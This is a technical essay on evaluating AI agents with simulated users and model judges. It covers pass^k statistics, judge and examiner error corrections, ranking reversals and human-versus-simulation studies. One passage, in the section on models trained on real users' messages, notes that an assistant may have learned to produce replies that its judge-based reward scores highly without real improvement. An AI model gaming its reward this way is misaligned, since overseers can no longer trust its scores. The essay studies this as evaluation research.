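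Separation also stops an examiner from scoring its own questioning. A judge that has asked a confusing question may blame the agent for the confused reply. It can also influence the verdict by deciding when to stop. In Ryu and colleagues' test, one serious failure outweighs any number of good reactions. If an agent fails in each situation with probability q, and the judge creates k independent situations, the agent fails overall with probability

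1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

An agent that fails 10% of the time has a 10% chance of failing overall if the judge tests it once, and a 41% chance if the judge tests it five times. The judge has no fixed number of attempts and stops when it considers the evidence good enough, so two equally good agents can get different verdicts because the judge tested one for longer. If the judge stopped at the first good reaction instead, more attempts would make an agent more likely to pass. Fixing the number of situations in advance would remove both problems, though some conversations would be wasted.

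A judge who is separate from the examiner can't ask the agent about anything missing from the record, such as what it did with the duplicate entries in a ledger.

A tester can fill some of these gaps without merging the roles by giving the examiner a few neutral questions to ask after the agent presents its solution, such as "What did you change in the ledger?" The judge can then use the replies alongside the tool log. The examiner has to ask every agent these questions, because asking them only after mistakes would hint that something was wrong. The tester should also save the solution and the state of the ledger before the first question, so that the judge sees the original work even if the agent notices a mistake while answering and fixes it.

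## From single verdicts to a score for the agent

After the last conversation, the tester combines the verdicts from all the runs into a score for the agent, usually an average over the test cases. If the judge awards points, each case contributes the share of its points that the agent earned. If the agent attempts each case several times, the tester averages the runs on each case first and then averages the cases, so that a case with ten runs doesn't count twice as much as a case with five.

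A program should calculate the total score from the judge's verdicts. Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026) describes a model judge that had to calculate totals using a simple formula. The totals looked plausible but were wrong, so the developers had the judge return only individual verdicts and added them up in code.

An average of points can hide unfinished work. An agent that earns two thirds of the points on every case never finishes a job, but it has the same average as an agent that completes two thirds of the cases and earns nothing on the rest. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of voice agents, avoids this problem by passing a conversation only if it reaches a minimum on every measure.

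### Repeated runs

Pass-or-fail verdicts also let the tester measure consistency. Let p be the probability that the agent succeeds in one attempt at a case. If the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p = 0.7, then for k = 4, pass@k is 0.992 and pass^k is 0.240. Pass@k suits work in which someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, while pass^k suits customer service, where every customer needs the right result the first time.

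*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, notes that pass^k predicts the results of new attempts only if the attempts are independent and the setup stays the same. The attempts would not be independent if the agent remembered earlier ones.

The tester has to calculate pass^4 and pass@4 for each case before averaging, because the average success rate doesn't determine either one. An agent with a 0.7 chance of success on every case has a pass^4 of 0.24. An agent that always succeeds on 70% of the cases and always fails on the rest has the same average success rate, but its pass^4 and pass@4 are both 0.70.

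Real agents fall in between. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. One agent fixed 34.4% of the bugs on average. If every bug had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 0.5%. The measured figures were 52.9% and 15.5%.

In practice, the tester doesn't know p. If the agent passes c of n runs, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run passed:

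C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 7 passes in 10 runs and k = 4, the estimate is 35/210, or 0.167. Raising 0.7 to the fourth power gives 0.240. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that, on average, this shortcut gives too high an estimate and counting groups gives the correct one.

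*One Success Isn't Reliability* reports both measures for 507 business tasks with 20 runs each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success and second on pass^20, so the choice of measure can change the ranking. The pass^20 figures use the shortcut, which still gives 0.36 for a task that the agent passed 19 times out of 20.

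### Separating the sources of variation

A score can change because the agent acted differently, the examiner replied differently, the judge reached a different verdict, or the tester chose different tasks. The tester can find out how much each affects the score by changing one thing at a time.

| What the tester does | What stays the same | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the saved transcripts again | The conversations | Variation from the judge |
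| Replaces the examiner's model or prompt | The agent, the tasks and the judge | The effect of the choice of examiner |
| Repeats whole conversations | All models, prompts and tasks | Variation from all three roles combined |
| Compares average results between cases | All models and prompts | Variation from the choice of tasks, after allowing for chance |

Bogavelli and colleagues tested four voice agents on 213 scenarios, running five conversations per scenario and judging each conversation three times. One measure was whether the agent stayed faithful to its instructions and the facts. Differences between conversations on the same scenario accounted for 40–65% of the variance in this measure, differences between scenarios for 21–42%, and repeated judging of the same conversation for 14–21%. The researchers attribute the variation between conversations to the agents, but some of it may come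 from the simulated callers, whose wording also changed each time.

Judging a transcript again shows only whether the judge is consistent. A judge that passes every confident report may do so every time, so the tester still needs human labels. Several judges can take turns, as *CyclicJudge* (2026) proposes. When each judge scores the same number of runs, differences in strictness between them cancel out, but any leniency they all share remains.

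Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, changed only the examiner. Their GPT-4o agent did τ-bench's 115 shop tasks three times with each of four models playing the customer. It succeeded in 67.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The standard deviation between runs with the same customer model was at most 3.5 points, so changing the customer probably explains most of the gap. A tester could measure how much a single examiner varies by cutting off saved conversations just after the agent's question and having the examiner answer each one several times.

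An agent's results vary considerably between runs even without an examiner. Bjarnason and colleagues tested agents without conversation and used unit tests as the judge. An agent's best and worst runs still differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model and harness. The variation remained even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's word choices least random.

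An agent's average score can stay nearly the same across runs even when its results on individual cases change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent through its test five times. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but on 16 of the 32 cases the agent's work passed the formal checks in some runs and failed them in others.

### Few cases or few runs

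If an agent attempts M cases once each and succeeds at a rate q, the standard error of its score is

√(q(1 − q) / M)

For a success rate of 0.7 on 23 cases, the size of TaskWeaver's own set, the standard error is 0.096. The 95% margin is about ±0.19, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.51 and 0.89.

Running the same cases more often helps less than adding new ones. Milletarì and Kundu split the squared standard error into two parts:

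v/M + w/(MN)

N is the number of runs per case, v is the variance of the true success rate between cases, and w is the average variance between runs of the same case. Extra runs per case reduce only the term containing w. For pass-or-fail results, v and w add up to q(1 − q), which is 0.21 here. The table assumes that v and w are equal.

| Test | Conversations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 23 cases, one run each | 23 | 0.096 |
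| 23 cases, five runs each | 115 | 0.074 |
| 115 cases, one run each | 115 | 0.043 |

These figures treat the cases as a random sample of the tasks the agent will face. If the tester only wants to know how the agent does on these 23 cases, v drops out, and five runs per case give a standard error of 0.030. Treating repeated runs as new cases makes a score look far too precise. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, that mistake gave a standard error of 0.025 instead of 0.073.

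Microsoft recommends at least five runs per case. Five runs will expose many unstable cases, but an agent with a 60% chance of success per run still passes all five about 8% of the time.

To compare two agents, the tester should give them the same cases and compare their results on each. Suppose agent A passes 16 of 23 cases and agent B passes 13. A passes four that B fails, and B passes one that A fails. The gap in pass rate is 0.13, with a standard error of 0.09, compared with 0.14 if the agents had attempted unrelated sets of cases. Even with the same cases, the gap could easily be due to chance.

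### How errors change the score

More cases reduce random variation, but they don't remove errors that consistently push the score in one direction. Let q now be the agent's true success rate with a faultless examiner, and let e be the share of conversations with a critical examiner error. If such an error always makes the agent fail, the share of conversations that end in success is (1 − e)q.

The judge makes errors too. Its sensitivity, s, is the probability that it passes a successful run, and its specificity, t, is the probability that it fails an unsuccessful one. The observed success rate, o, is the successful runs that the judge passes plus the unsuccessful runs that it passes by mistake:

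o = (1 − e)qs + (1 − (1 − e)q)(1 − t)

Barres and colleagues found a critical error rate of 0.12 in the shop tasks from the original τ-bench. With e = 0.12, q = 0.70, s = 0.95 and t = 0.90, the agent succeeds in 0.88 × 0.70 = 0.616 of the conversations. The judge correctly passes 0.616 × 0.95 = 0.585 and wrongly passes 0.384 × 0.10 = 0.038, so the observed pass rate is about 0.624.

The examiner's errors therefore lower the score by 8.4 points, and the judge's raise it by 0.8. The judge's effect is small only because its wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancel out at this success rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overrates weak agents and underrates strong ones. With these values of s and t, the judge switches from overrating to underrating when two thirds of the runs are successful.

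Errors also shrink the measured differences between agents. A true gap of 10 points appears as about 7.5 points (10 × 0.88 × 0.85, where 0.85 is s + t − 1).

Solving the formula for q gives the corrected score:

q = (o + t − 1) / ((1 − e)(s + t − 1))

With the unrounded observed rate, this is 0.5236 / (0.88 × 0.85) = 0.70, the true rate. Without the factor for the examiner, it is a correction Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied their own correction to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They estimated a judge's error rates from a tenth of the human votes. The correction brought the judge's estimates of six models' win rates closer to those from the human votes.

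### What the correction assumes

The judge has to do better than chance. If s + t = 1, it passes good and bad runs equally often, and the formula divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case and also assumes that the hand-labelled sample is independent of the runs in the test.

The judge's error rates must also be the same on the hand-labelled runs as on the rest. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs as similar or not, and estimated the model's sensitivity as 0.871 and its specificity as 0.968 from 164 labelled pairs. If the unlabelled pairs were harder to classify, the correction would be wrong.

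The examiner's part of the formula has weaker support, because not every critical error turns a success into a failure. If only half of them did, e should be 0.06 instead of 0.12, and the corrected score would be 0.655 instead of 0.70. The judge may also be less accurate on runs where the examiner made a critical error. For example, if the examiner asks for a flight on the wrong day and the agent books it, the transcript looks like a success.

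Finally, s and t are estimates. Suppose a tester has 23 cases and estimates the judge's error rates from 50 successful and 50 unsuccessful runs. Even if e is known exactly, the correction raises the standard error from 0.10 to 0.14, according to Lee, Zeng and colleagues' variance formula. The correction also removes an error of 0.08, but the raw score would still be slightly closer to the truth on average. With 500 cases, the corrected score would be clearly better.

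Microsoft suggests checking the judge on five to ten outputs that a person has already scored. This is a good way to find an ambiguous criterion, but five to ten outputs are far too few to estimate s and t. A judge that is wrong a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of scoring all ten correctly.

### When errors reverse a ranking

Examiner errors can change the order of agents because each question an agent asks gives the examiner another chance to make a mistake. If errors affected all agents equally, they would only shrink the gaps between agents. Suppose agent A asks five questions per task and would succeed 75% of the time with a faultless examiner. Agent B asks one question and would succeed 70% of the time. If each reply contains a critical error with probability a, independently of the others, A's rate falls to 0.75(1 − a)⁵ and B's to 0.70(1 − a).

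| Critical errors per reply | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| 1.3% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 3% | 64.4% | 67.9% |

The order reverses at an error rate of about 1.7%. The 1.3% in the table is the share of replies in AppWorld-UL that Chen and colleagues found to be wrong. Not every wrong reply is critical, but their sample was small enough that the true share of wrong replies could be as high as 3%.

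Dividing both scores by the same 1 − e would not restore the order, so the tester needs a separate e for each agent. With 3% of replies wrong, e is 14.1% for A and 3% for B, and dividing each score by its own 1 − e recovers the true rates. Shi and colleagues checked two conversations per task, from different agents, and had annotators label every user message as error-free, harmless or critical. Counting those labels separately by agent would give each agent's e, but critical errors were so rare in their test that comparing agents would take many more conversations.

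Judges can also reverse a ranking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded any lead for Gemma.

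The correction failed because the judge's s + t − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. A value near 0 means the judge is close to guessing, and no formula can make up for that. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. Another method, which starts from each model's human-labelled accuracy and uses the judge only to refine it, correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

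An examiner can also favour one agent. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) told simulated users to excuse a chosen agent's errors and accept its imperfect work. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, and three existing methods for checking simulated users failed to detect the favouritism. The researchers introduced it deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often it occurs naturally.

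However, rankings often stay similar when the examiner changes. *GAUGE* (2026) tested 12 variants of a customer service agent with six types of simulated customer, and the ranking stayed fairly stable (a rank correlation of 0.83), partly because the set included deliberately damaged agents that always scored 0. In *OccuBench* (2026), a model simulates the agent's working environment. Two capable simulators produced the same order for 24 of 28 pairs of agents and the same top three. Agents with similar scores are the most likely to change places.

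### What to report

Someone reading a score needs enough detail to judge how far these problems affect it. A report of a test with an examiner and a judge should state:

- the model, version, settings and full prompt for the agent, examiner and judge, and the agent's harness
- the number of cases, how the tester chose them, and the number of runs per case
- the examiner's critical error rate for each agent, and how many conversations people checked
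- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each agent, the number of hand-labelled runs behind them, and whether the score includes a correction
- how many conversations the tester repeated because of examiner errors (Bogavelli and colleagues repeated 12.0% of theirs)
- how the score treats runs without a verdict
- the standard error, and which sources of variation it covers

*VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, handles the last two points well. Of its 3,300 phone calls, 57 produced no verdict, and it counts them as failures. It also states that its error bars cover variation between repeated runs on the same scenarios, but not the choice of scenarios or grader errors.

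The tester should also save the transcripts, with tool logs and final states, and publish them where possible. Other people can then count the examiner's errors or try a different judge. Microsoft advises treating a revised set of criteria as a new measuring instrument, so a tester who changes the criteria should judge the old transcripts again before comparing old and new scores. Later models may train on published answers, so a tester may want to keep some cases private.

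## Whether results with simulated users hold for real people

A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike real customers. It may answer in full sentences, read every message carefully and never lose patience. Real people volunteer facts, forget what they wanted and leave early, all of which would count as errors in a simulated user. A simulated user's error rate therefore can't show whether an agent's score with it predicts the agent's score with people. Researchers have tested this by having people and models talk to the same agent about the same tasks.

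An examiner's resemblance to real people matters when the tester uses the score to forecast how the agent will do with customers. If the tester only wants to know whether an agent can find anomalies once someone has named the columns, an examiner that answers correctly is enough.

### People and 31 models on the same tasks

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares 451 people with 31 language models in the role of customers in τ-bench. The researchers recruited American adults online, gave them the customers' instructions, and had them chat by text with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three groups of people each covered all 165 shop and airline tasks, making 495 conversations. The models then played the same customers with the same agent.

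The researchers measured resemblance with the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four of them compare the customers' messages:

- communication style, such as length and politeness
- information, meaning how much the customer reveals and how early
- clarification, meaning questions and expressions of doubt
- reactions to errors, such as frustration, accusations and changes of plan

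Each of these four is an average over several countable features. If M is the model's figure for a feature and H is the people's, the score for that feature is

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o wrote something polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7.

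The fifth score compares ratings of the agent. The sixth, outcome calibration, compares the agent's success rates at five levels of task difficulty. Let w be the share of tasks at a level, p the agent's success rate there with the simulated user, and h its success rate with people. The calibration error is

E = w₁|p₁ − h₁| + … + w₅|p₅ − h₅|

and the score is 100(1 − E). Using levels matters because a simulated user could make hard tasks too hard and easy tasks too easy, and still produce the right average.

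| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reactions | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
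| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

The first row compares the groups of people with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, almost 17 points below the figure for people. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7.

The index is a poor guide for a tester who mainly cares about success rates, because they make up only a sixth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, has one of the lowest index scores, but its calibration error is as small as the error between groups of people.

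In the transcripts of one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, a person typed only those, later wrote "I am not sure" when asked to identify the order, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o replied in full sentences with extra context and finished in three. In an airline task, the agent told GPT-4o that a booking was for a different trip, but GPT-4o still told the agent to add three bags to it. The person with the same task refused the change and repeated that it was the wrong reservation.

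Some models also express doubt more often than people do, and others less often. GPT-4o sounded unsure in 14.6% of its messages, twice the rate for people, and UserLM-8B in only 3.0%. When things went badly, people were more likely to complain, and models were more likely to suggest an alternative. GPT-4o suggested one in 19.1% of its messages, and people did in 8.4%. These figures come from searching all of a customer's messages for words such as "instead", so they don't show how customers reacted to a particular mistake.

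The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, in up to 77.8% of conversations. It did worse with the four models trained to imitate people or their users than it did with people. The paper's abstract describes simulated users as an "easy mode" that inflates success, but this is true only of most of the general-purpose models.

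The study doesn't establish whether agents succeed more with simulated users because those users are patient and forthcoming, and a small follow-up experiment suggests that the connection is not simple. The researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and push back. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and revealed less at the start, as people do, but its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

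The people in the study were also acting, with no real purifier to return, and the researchers used a model to filter out conversations in which participants strayed too far from their instructions. Customers with their own money at stake may differ from simulated ones in other ways.

Models also rated the agent more generously than people did. When GPT-5.1 and the participants rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1's average was 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale for whether the agent seemed human, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for whether the rater would use the agent again. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

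τ-bench's scoring rule did not match people's opinions either. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the rule failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. Neither verdict is simply right. A customer can't see the database, so the customer may be satisfied with a refund to the wrong card, or may count a correct refusal as a failure.

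### Hard tasks, easy tasks and different speakers

Seshadri and colleagues found that the choice of simulated user could change an agent's success rate by nine points. They also tested a GPT-4o agent with about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To select the tasks, they first ran each of τ-bench's shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). Each participant did four of these tasks with the agent.

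The agent succeeded in 45.2% of its conversations with Americans, compared with 50.0% of the simulated ones. The differences were larger on some groups of tasks. Simulation underrated the agent on the hardest tasks, where it had always failed with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. It overrated the agent on moderately difficult tasks, where the success rate was 60% with the simulated customer but only 39.0% with Americans.

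Some of the first error would have appeared even if people and models behaved identically. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. That task then counts as one of the hardest, and the agent will probably do better on it next time, whoever plays the customer. The same effect can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the success rate in repeated runs would tend to move towards the average of 50%, not past it. But each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could make a large difference.

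The fit also depended on who the people were. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group present in every sample.

| Participants | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success rate between countries could be due to chance, but the difference between speakers of the two American dialects is clear and grows with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded with 52.1% of Standard American English speakers and 33.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers. A benchmark with one simulated customer would produce only one success rate, which couldn't show this difference.

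Seshadri and colleagues tried to reduce the calibration error by changing the simulated customer's instructions. Asking for less politeness reduced the error for speakers of African American English by 4.9 points but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer an Indian name and city reduced the error for India by 7.9 points, while a Kenyan name and city increased the error for Kenya by 8.6. Much of this may be noise, because 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level after the politeness change, but about nine would probably have moved if the researchers had repeated the five runs without changing the instructions.

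One study reports inflated success and the other reports errors in both directions, but both findings can be true, because an average can be too high even if the agent's score on the hardest tasks is too low. The studies also used different agents and tasks. The GPT-5.2 agent attempted every task and succeeded with most people, so there were probably few very hard tasks on which simulation could underestimate its success. Seshadri and colleagues gave each difficulty level equal weight, which allows more of the errors to cancel out. For speakers of Standard American English of all ages, the errors almost cancelled out, with success rates of 50.6% with people and 50.0% in simulation.

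A developer cannot learn what to fix from an average, even an accurate one. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of those with real people, while the customer alone was at fault in 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would put too much effort into the agent's own mistakes and too little into helping customers who misunderstand or leave something out.

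### Models trained on real users' messages

A model trained to be a helpful assistant tends to stay helpful when it plays a customer. One remedy is to train a model to write the user's messages instead. UserLM, for example, was trained to do this on WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT.

UserLM did poorly as a τ-bench customer, with an index of 62.0. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) tested it against 483 of the human conversations from the same study, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. The agent's success rate differed from that figure by 39 points with UserLM and by 21 points with Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model given only the benchmark's instructions. UserLM's messages look natural, but a τ-bench customer also has to remember order details, preferences and fallback plans, and people's chats with assistants seldom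 give it practice at that.

Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, CUE, converts a recorded conversation into a list of numbers representing the user's style and behaviour, then turns those numbers into written instructions, such as how much to say and when to object. It adds example messages from similar users and leaves the underlying model unchanged. The table compares CUE with two other ways of giving a model a personality: PPol, which generates descriptions of realistic users, and RealUserSim, which extracts them from real conversations. The figures are the differences, in percentage points, between the agent's success rate with simulated users and its success rate with people.

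| Customer's instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT 5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| With PPol | 45 | 22 | 34 |
| With RealUserSim | 43 | 11 | 32 |
| With CUE | 35 | 9 | 12 |

PPol made all three models behave more naturally than RealUserSim or CUE did, at least by a measure that PPol's developers had used to tune it. But it also moved the agent's success rate further from the rate with human users than the benchmark's plain instructions did. CUE moved the rate closer with Gemini, made no difference with GPT, and moved it further away with Llama. Testers therefore have to check success rates separately from how human the messages sound.

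Simulated users trained on real messages worked better in a different setting. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained one copy of a small assistant with a model instructed to act as a user and another with a model fine-tuned on WildChat, as UserLM was. They then tested the assistants with 283 people, who wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements and chose between two assistants' replies at every turn.

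People preferred the copy trained with the role-playing model to the original assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the copy trained with the fine-tuned model 58.1% of the time. The simulated users needed only a general aim, such as a blog post about learning a language, so the fine-tuned model did not have to keep track of a list of facts. A larger fine-tuned model produced a better assistant, but a larger role-playing model did not.

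The simulated tests would have given the wrong impression of the first copy. With the role-playing user, its score from model judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Suh and colleagues recommend testing an assistant with a simulated user it wasn't trained with. This reveals part of the problem, since the same copy scored only 72.9 with the fine-tuned user. But the original assistant scored 60.9 with that user, so even this test showed a 12-point improvement that people didn't notice. The assistant may also have learned to give responses that model judges score highly, since their scores were its reward in training.

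Role-playing users can be useful for training. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, a blog post, describes CollabLLM, a project that used a role-playing user to train an assistant. In a trial with 201 people, those who used the trained assistant rated their finished documents and the interaction more highly than those who used the original. The projects used different models and rewards, and it isn't clear which difference explains the better result.

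### What people do with the answer

In many tests the simulated user's job ends when the agent answers, but a real person still has to decide whether to believe the answer and what to do about it.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether models make the first decision, whether to rely on an AI's answer, as people do. They repeated the Rel-A.I. study, in which 50 people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose either to rely on it or to look up the answer themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the opening words varied in how certain they sounded. People relied on the most confident answers 83–90% of the time and on the least confident 6–15%.

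The best model, Mistral Small, differed from people by an average of 22.5 percentage points. On differences between subject areas, such as whether people trust an AI more in mathematics than in law, it was off by 8.3 points. Assuming no difference between subject areas would be off by 4.6 points, and repeating the study with new people would be off by about 3.5. The study used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and each trial was a single decision, so the result may not apply to stronger models in a full conversation.

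For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search.

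The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they received the full descriptions directly. People who used the models named one less than 34.5% of the time, and did worse than people who didn't use them. People often left out symptoms, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations. Even when a model mentioned one, many people didn't include it in their answers. A judge that read only the model's messages would have passed about twice as many conversations as the number in which the person answered correctly.

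Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with simulated patients. The simulated patients did better, their results varied less, and those results correlated only weakly with the human ones. A simulated patient has the whole description in its instructions, so it is less likely to leave out a symptom, and it can read a long reply without missing the important line. All three assistants are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a tester could not have discovered that people miss important information in the replies by using a simulated user that always takes in what it reads.

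### The case for a repeatable examiner

Developers often want to know only whether the new version of an agent is better than the old one. An unrealistic examiner may be good enough for that. Let q be an agent's success rate with people, and let b be the amount that the simulated user adds to it. For versions A and B, the measured difference is

(q_A − q_B) + (b_A − b_B)

If the simulated user makes life easier for both versions by the same 14 points, the bias cancels out and the difference is correct.

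Detecting small improvements with human participants is also expensive. With 495 human conversations per version and a success rate near 64%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between versions is about 6 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 2,000 conversations per version, or somewhat fewer if both versions do the same tasks. Simulating the user in 2,000 conversations would cost about $35 at the price Jain and Sandhu reported for Gemma 31B. The developer can also reuse exactly the same simulated user later, whereas a new group of participants may be more patient or better at typing than the last.

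Simulated users also let researchers replay a conversation from the same point. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* argues that researchers still need them for this reason. A record of real conversations shows what happened after the agent answered, but not what the user would have said if the agent had asked a question instead.

The weak point in this defence is its assumption that b_A and b_B are equal. That is plausible if version B differs from version A only in how it queries a database, because the customer never sees the change. It is much less plausible if the change affects the conversation. Suppose version B asks for five details in one message instead of one at a time. A simulated customer will probably supply all five, while a real person may supply only two. The test would then favour version B for combining its questions, even though this causes problems with real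 people.

In Wang and Hu's results, Qwen 72B was off by an average of 30.9 points, yet it ranked the 15 combinations of subject and certainty in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.87. That order depends mostly on how confident the answer sounds. On the smaller differences between subjects, Qwen was off by 19.6 points. A simulated user can therefore rank conditions correctly when the differences are large but be unhelpful when they are small.

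### Whether the ranking of agents carries over

To show that agents rank the same with simulated users as with real people, a study would have to test several agents with both groups on the same tasks. It would assign people to agents at random and measure success in a way that doesn't depend on the simulated user. Some of the agents would need to be close in quality, since almost any test can separate a good agent from a broken one. The study would also need enough human conversations to establish how the agents rank with people.

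Zhou and colleagues come closest to testing whether results with simulated users hold for real people. They used 351 real sessions in which people worked with an agent on websites, games, designs and other projects. Six simulated users replayed these sessions with nine agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the users' reactions. Acceptance counted in an agent's favour, and corrections and rejections counted against it. They compared the resulting ranking of agents with one based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent.

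One of the six methods came from *SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark of mathematics tutoring and document writing with 909 human conversations. Its best simulated users receive a profile of a real user's background and writing style. Their ratings of assistants correlated with people's ratings at 0.7. In the table, the ranking score reflects both the order of the agents and the gaps between them. The other two scores measure how closely the simulated users resembled real ones as a group, and how well each kept to the goals, requirements and manner of the person it represented.

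| Simulated user | Agent ranking | Resemblance as a group | Faithfulness to the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SimulatorArena* method, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile of the user, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Profile of the user, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile of the user, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained as a user | 27 | 82 | 61 |

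The most lifelike simulated users did not produce the ranking of agents closest to that of real users. The *SimulatorArena* method came closest, putting 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did (a Kendall correlation of 0.67), while Claude Sonnet 5 matched 26 (0.44). With only nine agents, this difference could be chance. A random ranking would match at least 26 pairs about 6% of the time but at least 30 less than 1% of the time, so the *SimulatorArena* ranking does contain information about real users' order.

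Simulated users can also score better on measures of resemblance because of a flaw in the simulation. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the simulated users wrote more messages than real users. When the researchers cut the conversations short, the simulated users looked more lifelike as a group but had fewer chances to inspect the work and ask for corrections.

These rankings reflect what users appeared to think of the work, not whether it was right. In one replay, a simulated user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered two image files and another supplied only text to paste into an image generator, but the simulated user called both results perfect. Real users can also be too easily satisfied. Differences in the tasks may also have affected the reference ranking, because the real sessions differed from agent to agent.

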